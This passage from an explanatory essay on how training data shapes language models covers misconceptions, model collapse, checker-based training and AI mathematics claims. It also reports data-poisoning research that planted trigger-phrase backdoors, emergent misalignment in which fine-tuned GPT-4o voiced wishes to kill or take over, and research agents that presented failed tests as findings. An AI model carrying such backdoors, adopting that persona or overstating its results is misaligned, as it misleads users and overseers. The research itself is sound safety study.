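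The choice of questions also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because Lin and colleagues arrived at 437 of them by discarding any that it consistently got right. But another family of models, which was not used to filter the questions, showed the same decline, from 44% for the smallest to 27% for the largest. And when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from the misconceptions and not from the wording of the questions.

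In terms of Angluin and Laird's theory, this is a shared mistake, and more text from the same sources would only reinforce it. The models also answered at a temperature of zero, so a misconception only slightly more likely than the truth would appear every time.

Different training helped more than greater size. Lin and colleagues report results for several models that appeared soon after the first tests. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's preferences between answers and gave WebGPT a web browser. Anthropic trained a model to behave as if it had been told to be helpful and honest, and DeepMind filtered the training text of its model Gopher more heavily for scientific sources. All of them improved on the original GPT-3. Three model families had enough results to compare, and among their largest sizes, bigger models were more truthful. Without its extra training, Anthropic's model still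 became less truthful as its size increased. WebGPT did best but still scored well below humans.

The web also contains corrections to popular myths, for example in medical writing. A model trained on both the myths and the corrections may need only a little further training to answer as the better-informed sources would.

### Training on a model's own output

Data can also harm a model without containing anything false. As people publish more text that language models have written, later models will learn from it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that if each model learns only from the previous model's output, the models lose rare things first and eventually nearly everything, which the researchers call *model collapse*.

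A simple case shows how it works. Suppose one word in every thousand of some text is "heron", and a model learns the frequency of each word perfectly. It then writes a thousand words, from which the next model learns. The chance that none of them is "heron" is

(1 − 1/1000)^1000 ≈ 37%

If a word is missing from the text a model is trained on, the model gives it a probability of zero, and none of its successors can bring it back. If the word survives, chance will probably have made it more or less frequent, and its frequency can change again in the next generation. A word that makes up 5% of the text is unlikely to vanish soon, but its frequency also drifts. Shumailov and colleagues show that in this idealised setting a single word always takes over eventually. Each word's chance of being the survivor equals its share of the original text, so "heron", at 0.1%, has a 99.9% chance of disappearing.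 According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the time it takes for a word to disappear is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data.

Quantities such as height lose their variety in a similar way. Each model estimates the spread of heights from a limited sample. If one generation's estimate is 20% too large and the next one's is 20% too small, the spread becomes 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its original size. Even if the estimates are right on average, repeated errors therefore shrink the spread towards zero.

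All this happens even to a model whose only errors come from limited samples. Real models make other errors too, because their form may not fit the data and their training procedure may be biased. *ForTIFAI* (2025) adds that common ways of generating text favour likely sequences, so even a perfect model's output would contain too many common cases. Lowering the temperature also makes common cases more frequent. This helped the chess models in *Transcendence* by removing rare blunders, but it removes rare correct outputs just as readily.

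Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it continue every passage, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for several generations. Each later model predicted the original articles less accurately than the one trained on real text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote something muddled about churches, and the ninth generation's continuation soon turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training, performance fell only slightly.

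### Keeping the original data

That exception matters because developers can keep their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of small language models on simple children's stories. For each generation, they either replaced the data with text generated by the previous model or added that text to all the earlier data. Replacing the data made models of every size tested worse at predicting the original stories. When the data accumulated, the predictions stayed as good or improved slightly. With replacement, performance worsened faster when the text was generated at a lower temperature.

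They also proved a result for a much simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Taking the error of the first model as 1, the error after n generations is

- 1 + 1 + … + 1 = n, if each generation's data replaces the last
- at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if all the data accumulates

The second sum never exceeds 1.65, however many generations there are. In generation i, the new data makes up only 1/i of the total, so its random errors shift the fitted line only 1/i as much and add only 1/i² as much squared error. After 100 generations, the error is 100 with replacement and at most about 1.6 with accumulation, even though only 1% of the data is original by then. Having more data explains only part of this improvement. If each generation gets just as much data but all of it comes from the latest model, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows slowly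 without limit.

The evidence from images is less reassuring. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces and let the data accumulate, the error still rose slowly. The generated faces continued to vary in the main ways, but glasses and accessories disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a different image model, trained on much less data, quickly lost quality even though the data accumulated.

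Later research still distinguishes between replacing old data with synthetic data and accumulating both. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes collapse as mathematically inevitable under full replacement, whatever the model's capacity, and reports an argument that languages with little written material may suffer earlier and more severely. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) notes that several studies have found accumulation prevents complete collapse. The paper tries to forecast a smaller loss, in which a model still works but produces some rare kind of case much less often than it should.

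Text from a language model can still be good training data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories used in Gerstgrasser's experiment, and very small models trained on those stories can write simple, coherent English. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe for training language models entirely on synthetic text. A model trained once on a capable model's output may miss whatever that output left out, but the omissions don't compound as they can in a long chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output.

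### A few hundred poisoned documents

The faults described so far are accidental, but people can also corrupt training data on purpose, which researchers call *poisoning*. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In each model's training text they hid 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents, meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

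Souly and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents were enough for a successful attack at every model size they tested, even though the largest models had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. No attack with 100 documents succeeded. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control some fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models safer because they train on more of it.

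The most likely reason is that the clean text almost never contained the phrase. The poisoned documents were a tiny part of the training data, but they were nearly the only examples of what follows the phrase, and extra clean text about other subjects doesn't contradict them.

Ordinary testing could miss the problem, because the poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger phrase. An attacker who knows the phrase can cause the failure at will.

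Souly and colleagues also gave existing models further training that included poisoned examples, this time to make them comply with harmful requests they should have refused. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour. The results remove one reason to think that size alone offers protection. They don't show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a subtle and dangerous behaviour in a leading model, because the largest model in the study is small by current standards and gibberish is easier to notice than most behaviours an attacker might want.

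### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The poisoned models learned the fault in their data, but in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case in which the fault spread much further. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes these examples as 6,000 requests for help with Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards, GPT-4o sometimes answered unrelated questions by expressing a wish to kill people or take over the world, although nothing of that kind was in the examples. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, where *misaligned* roughly means having aims that the developers would reject.

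The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report a rate of about 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen afterwards because they gave interesting results. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, which is the better estimate. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and these did not become misaligned, so further training on code was not enough to cause misalignment.

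In one example, Schreiber and Goldstein asked another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to finish a first-person sentence about what the speaker would do if someone betrayed their trust. The version trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life.

Training on bad advice can make a model broadly misaligned, as training on flawed code can. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o generate good and bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned it on each set separately. Bad advice in any of the fields caused broad misalignment, while good advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had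 slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice. Training that rewards cheating on tests can also cause misbehaviour elsewhere.

### Why the misbehaviour spreads

The leading explanation is that the model had already learned to imitate many kinds of character. A small change that makes it answer like a malicious character accounts for all 6,000 insecure answers. Learning to write insecure code while behaving decently otherwise may require a more complicated change.

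Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that separates a network's internal activity into patterns called *features*, and looked for features that grew stronger after the bad training. They named one the "toxic persona" because it responded to text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model caused misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned models largely removed the misalignment. They also produced misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each wrong answer and had no bad text to copy. This suggests that training brought out a harmful character that was already in the model.

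Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. When they strengthened a single feature, up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers became misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona in models before fine-tuning, which counts against the idea that the bad examples create it.

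If this is right, the behaviour came from combining the new data with ordinary fiction and web text that the model was trained on years earlier. A defender of the slogan can say that the older text was the garbage that went in, but that text had not made the original GPT-4o threaten anyone. A person who inspected only the new data would have had little reason to expect the behaviour.

### How common and how lasting the effect is

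The effect varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both of their training runs. Those two had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more susceptible. Other kinds of bad data can have a stronger effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow medical, finance and sports data gave misaligned answers to prompts on other subjects 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data, as opposed to model-generated data, caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

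Schreiber and Goldstein argue that models trained on insecure code become misaligned because they are trained for too long. Their models usually learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. By stopping early, they avoided misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Stopping early is useful to a company whose data has an unnoticed flaw, although the model will still have learned the flaw.

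Wang and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on 200 good examples completely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests that the standard test can miss misalignment that remains after such training. After 10,000 examples of good behaviour, a misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers in that test, but when the prompt resembled the original coding data, bad answers returned on two of the eight questions. The poisoned models were similar in that they behaved normally until the phrase appeared in their input.

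### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether it is safest to remove everything unpleasant from a model's training text, as the possible harm from stories about villains might suggest. Using models of one billion parameters, they kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse, in amounts ranging from 0% to 25% of the total. Then they tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

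The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100, where lower is better. *Steering* means pushing the network's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxic text while the network generates text.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
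| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic before correction than the one trained without it, as "garbage in, garbage out" would suggest, but it was less toxic after every correction. Adding more than 10% 4chan data began to reverse the benefit of steering.

Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts than separate directions to store them in, so some overlap. They measure the overlap between two concepts by the size of the dot product v₁ · v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the directions in the network's activity that represent them. If the product for toxicity and a harmless, useful concept is 0.8, moving the activity ten units away from toxicity also moves it eight units along the useful concept's direction. In a small artificial experiment, a concept overlapped less with the others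 when the network was trained on more examples of it. A model trained on plenty of abusive text may therefore represent abuse separately enough for people to remove it without damaging much else.

Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and harmed it more than the clean model. Weak steering is a fairer test. It reduced the 4chan model's toxicity score to 16.3 with very little damage, while medium steering did more damage to the clean model and reduced its score only to 28.3. The study used small models and an automatic measure of toxicity, so the best proportion of 4chan data for a large model could be quite different.

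Whether the 4chan posts were bad data depends on what the model was supposed to learn from them. They are poor examples of how to write, but they are useful for teaching a model to recognise abuse, just as a mail filter must be trained on some junk mail to recognise it.

### Which faults average out, which are copied and which spread

The amount of bad data doesn't reliably predict its effect. Abreu and colleagues' model was mostly right, although each of its sources was mostly ignorant or wrong. In the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 planted documents had their intended effect even though they made up less than a thousandth of one percent of the text.

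A model tends to copy a fault in its training data when nothing else in the data sufficiently contradicts it. Random errors about a fact differ from one another, so the right answer can still be the most common one. A popular misconception is more common than the right answer, and nothing contradicts a planted phrase, so a model copies both. It also copies gaps, since it has no examples to show that something is missing, and the gaps widen when each model in a chain trains on the previous one's output. More text from the same sources will not correct any of these faults. Correcting them requires something else, such as a different training objective, the original data or a more accurate source.

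Emergent misalignment doesn't fit this account of voting. GPT-4o had seen a vast amount of text that condemned murder, and none of the 6,000 pieces of flawed code it was then trained on endorsed murder. The fault spread because changing the model's general character was an easy way to fit a narrow set of examples. It is the hardest of these faults to find by checking the data, because someone who read all 6,000 answers would have found security flaws but no mention of killing anyone.

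## Training on answers a computer can check, 2024–2026

A language model that has learned a common misconception will not lose it by reading more of the same text. For some questions, though, software can check the model's answer by comparing a number with an answer key, running a program against a set of tests, or going through a formal proof line by line. A *checker* is any such procedure for accepting or rejecting a proposed answer. Since 2024, AI companies have used checkers to train language models in mathematics and programming. This gives the models some feedback that, like AlphaGo Zero's wins and losses, doesn't depend on imitating anyone.

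### Training without worked solutions

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method in detail. The researchers started with a *base model*, which had learned only to predict text, and skipped the usual next step of training it on people's worked solutions. They thought copying human reasoning would limit the model's performance to the level of the examples. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

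For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against tests, and rewarded the solutions that passed. (It also rewarded the model for laying out its answers in the required format.) The reward did not depend on how the model had reasoned. Training then made each solution more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

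Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one solution is right, its advantage is about +3.9. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question.

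Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. Both results are well above the average for human competitors. The model's solutions also became much longer, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches.

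Beating the average contestant is a modest achievement, and somebody could already solve the training problems, since they came with an answer key. But DeepSeek's researchers had not shown the model how to solve them, so what it learned at this stage did not come from copying their reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, since the reward didn't penalise either. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained DeepSeek-R1. This made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly lowered the model's performance.

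### How good the checker has to be

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of problem right in 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 200 of them include at least one right answer is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

A perfect checker will pick that answer out, so the model's poor accuracy only costs computing time. A checker that makes mistakes is less helpful. If a fraction p of the attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those and a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

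p / (p + f(1 − p))

| Attempts that are right | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 1 wrong answer in 100 | Checker that accepts 1 wrong answer in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| 2% | 100% | 67% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 1% |

More attempts do not improve these percentages, because the checker accepts the extra wrong answers at the same rate. A perfect checker accepts only right answers, so the model just has to be right some of the time. With an imperfect checker, the less often the model is right, the larger the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so harder problems need a better checker. A checker that accepts one wrong answer in ten is quite useful for problems the model solves half the time, but almost worthless for problems it solves once in a thousand attempts.

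Repeated training can do better than the table suggests if the checker's mistakes are random. Suppose the model learns to reproduce whatever the worst of these checkers accepts, which raises its share of right answers from 2% to 17%, and then repeats the process. With random mistakes, each round multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by ten, so the share of right answers rises to 67% after the second round and 95% after the third. But if the checker always accepts the same tenth of the wrong answers, those make up the other 83% of the model's answers after the first round. The checker accepts them all again, so the share of right answers stays at 17%.

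Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and likewise concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it happens. When errors are random, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

If both shares equal η, this is 1 − 2η, the same factor that Angluin and Laird found for noisy labels. In one of the studies, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a seven-billion-parameter model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, so the formula does not guarantee improvement. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do more harm, even if they are rare at first.

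Checkers also differ in the kind of mistake they tend to make. Programs that compare mathematical answers with a key seldom accept wrong answers, but they reject many right ones written in an unexpected form, such as "1/2" instead of "0.5". Software tests tend to accept wrong answers, because a faulty program can pass if no test covers its fault. When researchers gave one well-known set of programming problems 80 times as many tests, pass rates fell by up to 29%. In a study of language models as checkers, one model accepted about a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16% of the right ones. If 2% of attempts were right, only about 5% of the answers it accepted would be right.

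### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether training on checked answers gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem before and after such training. They compared the results using *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

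The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark in the study when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. Results were similar for programming and visual problems. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

An example with two problems shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first. The training method can cause this loss because a group of 16 attempts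 at the second problem has a 72% chance of containing no right answer. The model learns nothing from such a group, while training on the first problem keeps changing the model.

A model with hundreds of attempts might also reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had answered 25 such questions correctly, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning. They also found that the trained models' solutions were ones the base model was already likely to produce. They concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve.

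*Distillation*, which means training a model on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its base model however many attempts the two were given. This favours imitation, although DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned partly from checked answers.

Others have replied that the training in Yue's study was too short or badly organised. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider mix of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims gains beyond the base model, from training on problems in a planned order. The claim is plausible because a problem the model solves once in 10,000 attempts will almost never produce a reward,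 but practice on easier problems may raise its success rate enough for learning to begin. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result.

Even if they are right, their limit doesn't support the competence claim. The limit is that a trained model cannot exceed its base model when the base model gets hundreds of attempts and somebody else picks out the right one. Ashby's air molecules also occasionally spell out a correct equation, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random text would eventually contain every solution. A student who hands in 256 different answers, one of them right, has not solved the problem. Training that makes the right answer the usual one increases competence in the ordinary sense, whether or not it counts as a new ability. The limit is also set by the base model, not by the people who built it.

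### Random rewards

Another 2025 experiment cast doubt on the gains from this training. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained models with random rewards. One model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained about 21 percentage points on a standard mathematics test, compared with about 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Models from some other families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the gain must already have been in the model. One explanation, from *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), is that some test questions had leaked into the model's original training text, and the random rewards pushed it towards recalling the answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) focuses on *clipping*, a rule that limits how far each update can change the model. Combined with random rewards, clipping mainly makes the model's answers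 less varied, much like lowering the sampling temperature. This helps when the model's most common answer is right.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave the same solutions and the same random rewards to two versions of one model, saved at different stages of its original training. The results differed, so the gain depends on the state of the model and not just on which solutions receive a reward.

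Given these experiments, a higher test score after training on checked answers is weak evidence that the model learned anything from those answers, unless researchers also show that random rewards don't have the same effect. Correct rewards may still teach a model something, since the gains from random ones are limited to certain models and tests. A correct answer that nobody had found before would be better evidence, because the model couldn't have recalled it from its training text.

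### AlphaEvolve

People can also use a checker to find new answers without further training the language model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an evolutionary algorithm like those of the 1990s, except that it uses a language model trained on a great deal of code to change each program, rather than changing it at random.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers). The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Using it at two levels multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for complex numbers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the 4 × 4 case was one of 54 problem sizes AlphaEvolve tried. It matched the best known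 method for 38 and improved on it for 14.

Saving one multiplication matters because the same method can multiply large matrices by treating them as 4 × 4 grids of smaller ones. The work for N × N matrices then grows as N^2.792 instead of N^2.807. Methods with lower exponents already existed, but they are impractical for matrices of any realistic size.

The checker here is nearly perfect, since anyone can multiply out the formulas and compare the result with the definition. People corrected the claims about how new the method was, but nobody disputed that it worked. A method that Abraham Waksman published in 1970 takes only 46 multiplications, but it relies on a × b being equal to b × a. That is true of numbers but not of matrices, so his method doesn't help with large matrices in the same way.

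Mathematicians also improved the result quickly. In June, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 simpler operations that works in any number system that allows division by two.

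In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), researchers also used AlphaEvolve to lower the best theoretical exponent. It rewrote parts of a program they had already written to search for a better value, and each version took about five hours to run. Calculating with rounded decimals was fast and accurate enough to guide the search, but a small rounding error could have produced a false record. The researchers therefore converted the final solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything.

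The designers supplied the problem, the scoring and some of the starting code, but they did not have a 48-multiplication method.

### Proofs of open problems

A written proof is much harder to check than a formula. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems and warned that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review." Mathematicians can avoid some of this difficulty by translating a proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

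Lean can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, which was useful work but not a discovery.

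OpenAI's claims in 2026 had stronger support. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems by an early version of its model Astra. According to Quartz, each problem had been unsolved for at least ten years, and none of the ten Lean proofs left a step unproved. OpenAI put the computing cost at roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, took to be the cost of each problem. He noted that the company had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Without that number, nobody can tell how reliable the model is. But its failures don't cast doubt on the ten proofs, because an answer that passes a nearly perfect checker can be trusted however many wrong ones came before it.

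Much larger releases followed:

| OpenAI's claim | Computer checking | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| A case of the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid motion, September 2026 | Lean proof published | Researchers found that the Lean proof differs from the written one |
| 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, 6 October | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results | Three withdrawn and 14 revised soon afterwards |
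| The Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, 26 October | Lean proofs published | Experts are examining them |
| The existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics, 26 October | 1,147-page proof withheld | A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it |

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the 722 manuscripts, which came from the same unreleased model as the Navier–Stokes proof. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An independent group of mathematicians advised on the release but did not endorse the findings.

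Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives the first count of errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the three withdrawals to a wrong sign, which ruined an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI says it found the mistake in its own audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the revisions to the other 14 papers dealt with faulty proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

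Three of the 722 manuscripts had been withdrawn, but the error rate was unknown because experts had not had time to read most of them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable and some to contain serious errors, and he is most concerned about those without Lean proofs. Reading them is slow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his own favourite problems.

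### What a Lean proof leaves unchecked

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, but the statement may not mean what its author intended. If someone tries to prove something about a class of equations but writes a definition that no equation satisfies, the theorem covers no equations and is very easy to prove. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 possible faults in five sets of formal problems. These included empty statements of this kind and statements that were impossible to prove.

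A study by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem did not match the paper it came with, Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a computer has checked only the Lean proof, and a person still needs to check the one in the paper.

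OpenAI says its model has disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets an upper limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical problems. The hypothesis is a good test because most experts believed it, so imitating their writing would lead a model to answer that it is probably true. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, a Bulgarian report, names three computer scientists who will lead an independent review: Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams. If the disproof survives the review, it will be a clear case of a language model being right where nearly all its sources were wrong.

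The results that hold up are strong evidence against the claim that an AI system can't be more competent than the people who built it. Mathematicians had tried to solve some of these problems for decades. Several told *Scientific American* that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model might have come up with the questions as well as the answers.

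The results show what the model can do, but not how much of its ability came from training on checked answers. Some of the ideas behind them may also have come from people. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

### Speeding up training code

AI companies also use their models to build AI, so the models can be compared with their designers at the designers' own work. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates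 that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

This is close to a direct test of whether a model can outdo its builders at part of their job. But Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and it doesn't say what a human could achieve in a week. The company also warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would become 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code.

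Anthropic's evidence on research judgement is more mixed. Anthropic had various models suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

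### Research with no answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that requires this kind of judgement. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each one, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had to write its own paper on the same questions. It had six days, $3,000 of access to the model and additional computing for experiments. The original researchers then marked the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

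The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and similar to ones they had tried themselves. But they rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

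Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers had their own approaches to the same questions, and they knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human help, and they say this could have influenced the study's design. The team repeated one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures. They could not properly test Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited it in this kind of work.

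The research results probably differ from those on Anthropic's speed-up task because only the speed-up task came with a good checker. A model can time a program and run its correctness checks within one session, then try again. A research paper took six days to produce and needed an expert to judge it. If an agent wrote an acceptable paper 2% of the time, 200 attempts would cost up to $600,000 in model access alone, and someone would still have to identify the acceptable papers.

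But the agents did have a checker of sorts, since they could send their drafts to AI reviewers. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues call this a gap between generating research and verifying it. So a lack of warning can't fully explain why the papers were bad.

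The reviewer may still have been too weak to help. It called most drafts a "Weak Reject" when the experts thought they were far worse, and it listed the most serious faults alongside minor ones. Rejecting every draft also makes it hard to tell which is closest to acceptable, just as DeepSeek's model learned nothing from 16 wrong solutions. Because both papers were bad, nobody knows whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one.

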